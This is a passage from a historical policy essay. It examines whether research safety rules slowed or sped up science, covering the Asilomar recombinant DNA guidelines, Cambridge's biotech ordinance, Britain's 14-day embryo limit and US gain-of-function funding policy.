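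| High | Air locks, showers on the way out, treatment of waste air and liquids, rigorously tested bacteria | Making one of the more virulent human germs resistant to a useful antibiotic |

A few experiments stayed off limits because the organizers thought no existing laboratory could contain them. These were cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful. Apart from these restrictions, the moratorium had become a mostly procedural rule.

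The new rules were clearly more permissive than the moratorium for some experiments, such as attaching virus DNA to plasmids, which scientists could now do if they had a good enough laboratory. They were stricter for others. In 1974 the committee had asked only for care with mammal DNA, but the new rules required weakened bacteria, which researchers were still developing. The rules look more permissive when compared with what laboratories were actually doing, because *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations, reports that laboratories around the world had officially or unofficially stopped until the meeting.

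The moratorium could have ended sooner without guidelines. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but wanted to end the moratorium with or without them. The meeting seemed headed for deadlock until the last night, when several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The next morning nearly everyone accepted the organizers' rules. The rules presumably gave scientists some protection, because someone who had followed them would have been easier to defend in court than someone who had followed none.

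The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules almost at once and spent the next year turning them into full guidelines. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued these on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 (least restrictive) to P4 (most restrictive) and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and everyone it funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to require them, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that they were not law. An agency could enforce them only on researchers who took federal money, not on companies paying for their own work.

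The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that Fredrickson considered restarting the research most urgent, so he issued the guidelines before completing the environmental impact statement. This is better evidence of an intention to get work moving than any known for the people who drafted the Pentagon's directive.

The guidelines were hard to loosen. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 version had no clear process for revision, so a proposal to change a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Scientists also needed evidence of safety to relax the rules, but Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions hampered attempts to find out how big the risks were.

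The NIH finally relaxed the guidelines in December 1978. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that somebody celebrated by sending the health secretary a spoof telegram from the Vatican. In January 1980, when the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

Walters, who helped run the system and approves of it, thinks that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. Critics of the rules would hardly dispute that they caused a delay. The guidelines slowed academic science compared with having no rules, but sped it up, perhaps by years, compared with keeping the moratorium until someone could prove the work safe.

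### The race to clone the insulin gene

Diabetics in the 1970s relied on insulin from animals, and several teams wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Yi's history covers three of these teams, and the rules forced each to change its plans.

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Howard Goodman's laboratory began with rat insulin. In January 1977 a researcher there started using a plasmid called pBR322, mistakenly believing it was ready for use, before the NIH had certified it. The team discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene. They eventually destroyed these clones and published an experiment with a different plasmid. Some people later suspected that this experiment had not happened as described, because the team had finished it only three weeks after the NIH certified the second plasmid.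 An observer in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". People who ignore a rule lose little time to it, though Goodman's team did lose its first clones because of this one.

Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory to clone human insulin DNA, a stricter requirement than Asilomar's moderate containment for mammal DNA. The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, had banned P4 work. Gilbert took his experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain, where by Yi's account his team could clone only rat genes.

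Boyer had founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976. He had seen rule-breaking derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 Genentech hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting one from human cells.

The synthetic gene faced fewer restrictions because biologists knew exactly what was in it. The main worry about natural mammal DNA was that a random fragment might carry a hidden virus. The Asilomar organizers had recommended only low containment, with ordinary plasmids, for purified, nontoxic DNA with a known function. Riggs later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

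Genentech announced on 6 September 1978 that its scientists had cloned the human insulin gene in bacteria (the date is from *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*, a history of another biotech drug). The drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Yi argues that without Asilomar, someone else might have won.

That claim is plausible, but it is about who won and how. Showing that the guidelines made insulin arrive sooner would require evidence that the synthetic method was faster than an unrestricted attempt with natural DNA, and that Boyer would not have chosen it without the guidelines. Yi doesn't try to show either. The two university teams would almost certainly have moved faster without the rules. The guidelines did encourage the invention of a technique that Yi regards as fundamental to the biotech industry.

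The guidelines also did not bring in the first money, since Boyer and Swanson started Genentech two months before the NIH issued them. Yi gives more credit to a patent. Stanford applied to patent Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter calling for a moratorium. The patent office accepted most of the claims to the process in March 1975, and Yi says this gave Boyer the impetus to found the company.

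The guidelines did help Cohen defend the patent. At a symposium in June 1976, scientists accused him of trying to use the patent to control DNA research. He replied that Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines, so the patent would make the research safer. Cohen was using a safety framework to make a commercial project respectable, although it doesn't seem to have silenced the critics. Within days he told Stanford's patent manager that he would not object if the university gave up the patent.

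### The federal law that never came

People often praise Asilomar for preventing legislation by showing that scientists could regulate themselves. If a strict law would otherwise have passed, the guidelines sped up the field even though they delayed individual experiments.

Congress considered regulating recombinant DNA research by law. In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed making the NIH guidelines compulsory, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible imprisonment. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license and regulate laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills. None became law, and Kennedy eventually withdrew his support for his own.

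The order of events casts some doubt on the claim that self-regulation kept Congress away. All this happened after Asilomar, and Distillations argues that press reports of the meeting first brought recombinant DNA to national attention. If Berg's committee had kept quiet, the bills that were later defeated might never have been introduced.

The bills failed for several reasons. Scientists lobbied hard against them, with Cohen heavily involved. No accident happened, which made the matter less urgent. The guidelines probably helped too, because opponents could point to a system already running. According to Walters, Congress was asking whether the NIH committee was sufficient. The scientists kept their system partly by giving outsiders a place in it. In late 1978 the health secretary pressed Fredrickson to add a wider range of people to the committee, and from 1979 this broader group continued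 as the main overseer.

It's also uncertain how much a law would have slowed research. Kennedy's commission might have been slow to license university laboratories, but Ottinger's proposal would mainly have added penalties to rules that most academics already had to follow. Walters thinks that the threat of a law may itself have delayed the relaxation of the guidelines.

By about 1980 firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting projects to the NIH committee, even though it had no power over them. Fredrickson was pleased with this arrangement and believed it had prevented delays in moving the technology from the laboratory to the factory. He was judging his own agency's work, but firms that chose to apply must have valued the committee's approval.

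### Cambridge writes its own rules

The historian Robin Scheffler makes a stronger case that rules can attract business. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) examines local rules in Greater Boston, now home to the world's densest cluster of biotech firms. Most historians had focused on the federal debate and treated the local ones as secondary.

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. It announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

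At public hearings, Vellucci asked why anyone would do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The Asilomar scientists had thought about what happened inside a laboratory, but Vellucci talked about sewers and neighbours. This made recombinant DNA a question of public health, over which cities had broad powers. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up the Cambridge Experimental Review Board to assess the danger.

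The board's members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders. Scheffler reports that they acted as a kind of citizens' court, and Distillations says they heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The resulting ordinance banned P4 work, required health monitoring of researchers, and created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to supervise the laboratories. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it also applied to private companies.

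Cambridge's rules slowed university scientists down. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT and one of the Asilomar organizers, complained that the city had forbidden experiments that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or farther away until their laboratory was ready. The city's health commissioner accepted that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere. Judged only by events up to 1979, Cambridge is a clear example of a safety rule holding up research.

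### Why companies came to want the ordinance

At first biotech firms avoided strict towns. Genentech's lawyer recalled that the company chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and that people were marching in Berkeley chanting "we shall not be cloned". Cetus, a Berkeley firm, put its gene-splicing laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them.

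Biogen began with a similar attitude. Scientists including Gilbert planned the company in Geneva in 1978, and it spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single government could stop its work. When Biogen looked for an American site in January 1980, one of its investors warned that the Cambridge committee would limit the company's work and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen told Cambridge that the city was "only a preference".

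Its internal documents suggest a firmer view. The American scientific advisers said that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance". A vice president in Geneva noted that Cambridge had stricter rules than the rest of the country. But he had found no suitable sites in Somerville, and officials in Malden had raised concerns. He preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities".

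Biogen helped to bring the rules back. The city had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978 while changing its other laws, and by 1980 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen's letter of inquiry exposed the repeal. The company then negotiated a new ordinance that also covered industrial production, and accepted inspections, health monitoring, fees and sterilization of its waste, when a company that only wanted fewer rules could have kept quiet and moved in.

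The company refused to accept a full permit review every year, saying that "the rug could be pulled out from underneath" a plant that had cost millions. Even a small annual risk adds up. If the city had a 5% chance of refusing each year (an invented figure), a plant would have only about a 60% chance of passing ten reviews. The council replaced the annual review with an annual inspection and passed the ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci voting against.

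The arrangement survived an accident. In June 1982, while Biogen was seeking permission for a larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president took water samples from the sewers himself. The plant still opened a year later. Vellucci attended the ceremony and, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's account, declared that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes".

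Vellucci's remark suggests another reason the opposition faded. Cambridge had lost much of its manufacturing, and in 1980 Massachusetts voters had limited property taxes, so the city badly needed new business. Before one public hearing, Vellucci privately warned the head of another biotech company, "I'm going to roast you", but told him not to worry because he wanted the firm there. The ordinance let politicians say they had dealt with safety, but they also had a financial motive to welcome the industry.

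Scheffler argues that certainty mattered so much because laboratories are expensive buildings. They could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and were hard to convert to anything else. Venture capitalists wanted to pay for scientists, not "bricks and mortar", so firms needed construction loans from ordinary banks. A bank could lose its money if a town objected halfway through construction. Investors gain most from waiting for an answer in situations like this, where they can't recover what they spend.

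Banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a firm had been through the city's approval process. These requests are unusually direct evidence that a safety framework reassured the people providing the money, even if the documents also had a routine legal use. Some firms needed approval urgently. Repligen had promised in its business plan to have a working laboratory by 23 January 1986, and the city scheduled the final inspection for 21 January.

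Any town in Massachusetts without an ordinance could still pass one or ban the work. In the mid-1980s, the state's highest court ruled in a case about toxic chemicals that towns could restrict hazardous research more tightly than federal law did, without having to explain why. A lab in a town without an ordinance therefore could not know what rules it would face.

By the 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, was offering towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's. In 2009 it began rating towns from bronze to platinum, and copying Cambridge was the clearest way to reach platinum. By 2024 about 90 communities in Greater Boston had rules. Companies did not welcome all local regulation, and in a 1990 survey two-thirds of firms worried that it would be an obstacle. The industry wanted predictable rules that were already in place, and disliked negotiating new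 ones in town after town.

### Rules or universities?

Biotech firms may have gone to Cambridge because of Harvard and MIT rather than its safety rules. Their founders were often professors who wanted to stay close to their laboratories. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's study, cites the talent at local universities as an additional reason.

The case of the Genetics Institute can help separate the two explanations. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist, founded the company in 1980 and wanted it to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. It first chose a building in nearby Somerville, which had no university gene-splicing and had never written rules for it. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981. The city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a ban, so the company gave up on the site.

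The Genetics Institute then tried a part of Boston that contained Harvard Medical School. Boston had no rules either. Hundreds of residents came to a hearing, many of them already angry with local hospitals over a diesel power station. After heavy lobbying by researchers, Boston passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's, and the company opened its laboratory. But it couldn't expand into manufacturing there, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

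All three places were close to Harvard, so proximity alone can't explain why the company had so much trouble in two of them. Firms wanted to be in the area because of the universities, and the settled rules help explain which city they ended up in. But this evidence comes mainly from one company, with Biogen's search as a second case, and the sites differed in other ways. Somerville had few suitable buildings, and the Boston site was too small for a factory.

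It's also hard to separate the effect of the ordinance from the effect of the debate that produced it. By 1980 Cambridge residents had watched Harvard and MIT do this research for several years without a disaster, and no citizens came to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982. People in Somerville, by contrast, were hearing about a gene-splicing laboratory next door for the first time. A city that had held the same long debate but passed no ordinance might have been just as calm, though a bank would have had no certificate to ask for.

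California is the best evidence that the ordinance was not essential. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's faster early growth there to less stringent regulation than in Massachusetts towns. Genentech started work in a town where nobody objected, and a firm in that position has little to gain from a rule. Rules were useful in Greater Boston because people there had objected and could object again.

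Even if the ordinance attracted firms, some of Cambridge's gains came at its neighbours' expense. Moving a laboratory from Somerville to Cambridge doesn't make the technology arrive sooner. The Genetics Institute did lose time looking for a site, though, and a settled rule in Somerville might have spared it that search. Scheffler shows convincingly that local rules influenced where companies built and helped them borrow, but doesn't measure whether the rules made the industry as a whole grow faster.

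### What the scientists thought afterwards

Berg had wanted to slow a few dangerous experiments, but by 1977 he was spending much of his time fighting attempts to restrict the whole field. Asked on television that March whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time, but that he wasn't sure what he would do if faced with the choice again. He told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In February 1978 he drafted a new letter, saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment and had "strikingly altered our assessment". He never published it, because the political threat was already fading. Later in life he admitted that "we bungled things", but he was proud of Asilomar.

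For several years, the man who led Asilomar thought it might have slowed research, which doesn't fit the idea that it was a clever way to speed research up.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for a research institute concerned with risks from AI, Grace (2015) also found that the moratorium had slowed promising work. Every scientist appears to have obeyed it, despite some disagreement. Grace concluded that most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real. Better laboratory safety was useful either way, because many people entering the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs. Berg later counted the physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results.

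Other critics complain that the organizers left out the larger questions. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control the research, but they didn't. Susan Wright, a historian of the period, calls the meeting "an inherently political event" in remarks published by the campaign group Biosafety Now in *spineless again*. In her view, it existed to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organizers had to keep out military, industrial and medical questions.

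The narrow agenda had a practical purpose. Scientists who disagreed about the danger of a tumour virus could still agree on gloves and air filters, but no level of containment would have satisfied someone who objected to altering human genes at all. Leaving such people out made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days, which helped the work restart. It did nothing to persuade them, and in 1977 some of them shouted "we will not be cloned" at a National Academy of Sciences forum. Asilomar made gene splicing acceptable to funders and most biologists well before the public accepted it.

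The hazards the Asilomar scientists feared have largely not appeared. Walters writes that the research turned out to pose no unique dangers. The precautions probably aren't the reason, since nothing terrible happened after the NIH relaxed them either. To the extent that the guidelines and the Cambridge ordinance sped up gene splicing, they sped up the arrival of insulin and other medicines without causing the feared epidemics. Nobody could have known this in 1975, and disputes over altered viruses later revived the question of laboratory accidents.

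The conference's agenda did not cover some later harms. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. Weapons are a bigger worry. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that three respected Soviet scientists attended the meeting while hiding their connection to their country's biological weapons programme. Containment rules could not restrain people who wanted to make dangerous organisms on purpose. Grace found in 2015 that recombinant DNA did not seem to have made biological warfare much more dangerous, and Baltimore thought natural germs were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

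## Replacing a ban or a pause with review: embryos and enhanced viruses

At Asilomar, biologists lifted a halt on gene splicing that they had called themselves. Politicians had more say over research on human embryos and enhanced viruses. In 1985 Britain's House of Commons voted for a bill to ban most embryo research. Five years later Parliament licensed the research instead, but forbade anyone to grow an embryo for more than 14 days, a limit that is still in force. In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make certain viruses deadlier or more contagious. In 2017 it began replacing this pause with a review system, which it has since scrapped, and in July 2026 it banned funding for the experiments it considers most dangerous.

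### The Warnock report

Britain had no law on embryo research in 1978, when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born there. IVF often left doctors with spare embryos, and people disagreed about whether scientists could experiment on them. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on this and other questions.

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes how the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Some people believed that an embryo deserved full protection from fertilization, while others wanted to let scientists study embryos for as long as they could keep them alive. In July 1984 the committee recommended allowing research up to a fixed day, without trying to settle who was right.

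The members considered day 5 and day 11, when an embryo starts and finishes implanting in the womb. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed day 14, when the primitive streak, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, appears. After about that point, an embryo can no longer split into twins. McLaren thought that if she had to say when she "began being me", she would choose that point.

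Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to check. She admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, but said that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. Three committee members opposed embryo research altogether and refused to endorse the recommendation. Critics on both sides complained that there was no moral difference between a 13-day embryo and a 15-day one.

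The 14-day limit barely restricted scientists at first, because until 2016 they could keep embryos alive for only about seven days. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the limit may have been just "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". Such a rule is close to ideal for a sponsor deciding whether to fund embryo research, because it might make the work acceptable without restricting it.

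### The ban that nearly passed

The limit didn't persuade Parliament at first. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the Warnock report in the autumn of 1984 firmly opposed embryo research, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011). In December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban the creation and use of human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The bill passed its second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66.

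The bill never became law, and more than half of MPs didn't vote on it. But it makes a ban a much more realistic baseline for embryo research than for autonomous weapons, which no legislature was close to banning in 2012.

Scientists had started preparing their own rules before Powell introduced his bill. An internal memo at the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public research funder, proposed setting up voluntary licensing with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The memo said that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was thought to be about to ask both bodies for urgent self-regulation. This is unusually direct evidence that people in government saw a safety framework as a way to prevent a moratorium.

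The result was the Voluntary Licensing Authority. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, applicants had to explain why they couldn't get the same information from animals and show that their work was relevant to a clinical problem such as infertility or genetic disease.

Scientists also campaigned on the medical benefits, especially preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), the testing of IVF embryos for a genetic disease before transferring a healthy one to the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when pollsters asked people to suppose that it would help eliminate genetic diseases. PGD also divided the opposition, because Powell approved of it and said his bill would allow it, which lost him the support of some anti-abortion campaigners. Researchers replied that nobody could develop PGD without the experiments he wanted to ban.

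Theodosiou and Johnson argue that Powell's challenge to produce evidence of such projects pushed scientists into developing PGD. They had known how to determine the sex of rabbit embryos since 1968, but few had shown interest in using the technique on humans. McLaren wrote a pessimistic review of PGD in July 1984, but by March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she was calling it "just around the corner". If this is right, the threat of a ban sped up a technology before any law legitimized it.

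A rival explanation is that, at about the same time, scientists learned to copy tiny amounts of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which made it much easier to test a single cell. When the embryologist Robert Edwards heard about PCR at a meeting in November 1986, he reportedly danced around the room. Theodosiou and Johnson point out that animal researchers had managed without PCR, but the team that achieved the first human pregnancies after PGD used it.

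That team announced its success five days before the Commons voted in 1990. Its leader, Robert Winston, thought the news had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament.

### What the 14-day limit bought

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that came sooner. Within that limit, researchers needed a licence from a new independent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act was more restrictive than having no law, but it allowed embryo research that Powell's bill would have stopped.

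It is hard to say how much of that was due to the limit. MPs already knew about it when they voted for Powell's bill, so it clearly wasn't enough by itself. By 1990 they had also seen five years of voluntary licensing and a medical success. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in IVF clinics, says that creating the HFEA was crucial to passing the Act because it made scientists publicly accountable. The limit probably helped persuade MPs who wanted treatments for genetic disease but feared where the research might lead, since they could vote for the research knowing it would be restricted.

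In the US, a federal advisory board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before the Warnock report, and another panel supported it in 1994, but it never became federal law. Congress still barred federal money for the research, though privately funded American scientists could work with fewer restrictions than their British colleagues.

Britain's arrangement has also allowed for new techniques. In 2015 Britain became the first country to allow mitochondrial replacement, which lets women with certain inherited diseases have healthy children using part of a donor's egg. Cavaliere notes that supporters argued, much as in the embryo debate, that the technique would do good and that scientists could now do it.

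### When science caught up

In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the US, grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped by day 14, although only the British team was legally required to, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, published reports of later experiments also describe researchers stopping within the 14-day limit. The same article found that at least one proposal to move the limit had appeared every year since 2016.

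In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists follow in many countries, stopped listing the growth of embryos past 14 days as prohibited research. The HFEA has since asked the government to change the law and proposed a limit of 28 days. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days, with case-by-case review of projects that go past day 14. Researchers would have to justify a specific limit for each of these projects, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence.

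The limit now holds research back. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics said in a June 2026 briefing that scientists were destroying embryos at day 14 because of the law rather than because they couldn't keep them alive. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign against Powell's bill, says the limit also discourages projects that would come close to day 14 without passing it, but doesn't say how many.

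Smajdor is suspicious that scientists accepted the limit when they couldn't keep embryos alive long enough to reach it, and asked to extend it once they could. She also thinks the public supports an extension because it heard about the benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain. In her view, their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, replies that the council's working group deliberately consulted people from marginalized communities and those with experience of the treatments, and that the public wants research on miscarriage and stillbirth.

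Smajdor is probably right about why scientists accepted the limit so easily in the 1980s. But they have kept to it for the ten years in which it has restricted their work, and those who want to change it are asking Parliament first.

### The American pause

In late 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year while governments considered what to do.

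People came to call such experiments gain-of-function research, a term that caused confusion for more than a decade. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and that most such changes are harmless.

In 2014 government laboratories shipped live anthrax that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but in October the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. The rules have changed several times since then.

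| Date | Experiments covered | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Those expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | Paused funding, unless an agency head declared the work urgently necessary |
| December 2017 | Those expected to produce a germ that was likely both highly contagious and highly virulent in humans | Funded them only after a review by the health department |
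| May 2024 | Similar, but the germ need only cause moderate disease | Planned a broader review, to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Ordered a halt to funding until a new policy was ready |
| July 2026 | Seven kinds of dangerous result, in any germ | Banned funding, with an independent review of borderline projects |

The 2017 system applied only to the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH. The pause technically continued for every other department, because none of them set up a review.

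Reviewers considered eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the new germ be a "credible source" of a future pandemic. Without this criterion, scientists could create a threat that would never otherwise have existed and then justify creating it by the need to study it.

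### Four proposals in seven years

The health department examined only four proposals under this system. The pause had frozen two of them in 2014, and the department approved both after a review in 2018, with changes to reduce the risks. It funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, submitted in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

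The review was stricter than its critics sometimes suggested, since only two of the four proposals passed with their riskiest work intact. Critics complained that too few projects were reviewed.

Part of the reason was the policy's definition, which covered only germs likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. Epstein describes the virus that causes Covid-19 as only modestly virulent, so an experiment expected to create something like it might not have qualified for review. The policy also exempted vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses, even if the work produced a dangerous germ. It didn't apply to privately funded research.

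Before a project went to review, somebody also had to decide that a result was "reasonably anticipated". In practice, the NIH made this first decision, about research it was considering funding. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, found the department's policy unclear about how the department reviewed and approved proposals, and called for a proper standard for "reasonably anticipated".

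A survey of biosafety staff suggests that a lot of work may have escaped review. Of the 361 people who answered the question, 63 said their institution did research that might create germs of this kind. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein thinks that either the specialists didn't know what the policy covered or the policy was missing most of the research, and finds neither possibility reassuring.

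Researchers may also have dropped or redesigned projects to avoid the review, as some weapons developers may have done with the Pentagon's. Nobody seems to have counted the proposals that scientists chose not to write.

The 2017 framework sped up the two frozen projects if the alternative was an indefinite pause, but it slowed them down compared with having no rule. It changed little for most other virus research, except perhaps by making the field look better supervised. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 defence of the field by virologists, said the rare experiments that could create a pandemic threat were "subject to stringent oversight" and cited the department's review. By the start of that year, the review had examined three proposals since 2017. The virologists were using the framework as a source of legitimacy, but it doesn't seem to have won over many of their opponents.

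### From review to ban

Covid-19 began in Wuhan, a city with a laboratory that studied and altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Many virologists think the virus came from an animal market. Epstein judged in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence either way. The NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have produced the pandemic.

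The NIH had decided that the Wuhan project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 review. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul said the NIH had paid for gain-of-function research there, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul was using the term for research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci was using it for research that required the department's review. Each was right by his own definition, but their dispute showed that the framework had done little to settle what the government was funding.

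In 2024 the Biden administration tried to repair the system with a policy that removed the exemptions for vaccines and surveillance and lowered the threshold from severe disease to moderate. The policy also dropped the requirement that a germ be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein finds this hard to explain and worries that it could look as if some agency wanted to do the forbidden experiments.

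The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of using the "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight. The replacement missed its deadline by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

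The new rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ban federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by, for instance, making a germ more contagious, helping it resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. A project that might fall under the ban must go to a single government-wide review body, which makes sure that it doesn't. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Private research remains legal, although universities that take federal money must report any such work they do with other funding.

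### What researchers lost

The two projects frozen in 2014 waited more than three years, and they are the best evidence that the earlier rules delayed work. Whether the delay was a loss depends on what the projects would have found, and the department made them safer before approving them. Two projects are also too few to say much about the whole field.

The 2025 suspension affected more people. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. The suspension also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with altering a germ. In both cases, a safety rule delayed work that it probably wasn't meant to stop.

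Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the 2026 policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, says it could prove too strict or too lax, depending on how officials apply it. It's too early to measure either effect.

### Why one framework lasted

The simplest explanation is that Britain set a clear limit. Anyone can check whether an embryo is 14 days old, but scientists can only estimate how dangerous a virus will be before they make it. Some researchers objected to the American rules for this reason, saying they wouldn't need to do an experiment if they already knew the result. Epstein replies that a rule that waits for the result is useless. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that virologists couldn't have just copied the British approach.

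The NIH tried something similar in Wuhan, requiring the laboratory to stop and report if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. But this was a condition in a single grant that most people had never heard of, and growth in a dish is only a rough guide to how a virus behaves in people.

Britain also had an independent regulator that covered public and private laboratories, while the NIH helped decide which of its own projects needed review. These differences must have made the American system harder to trust. But oversight that involves a funder doesn't always fail. The MRC helped create Britain's voluntary licensing, and the NIH's recombinant DNA committee kept enough support to survive the push for a federal law.

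Secrecy may have done more damage. The recombinant DNA committee had brought in outsiders, but the health department approved new experiments on enhanced viruses without telling the public. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticized this secrecy before Covid-19 became a political issue. A later GAO audit found that the department still didn't always share key information about its risk reviews.

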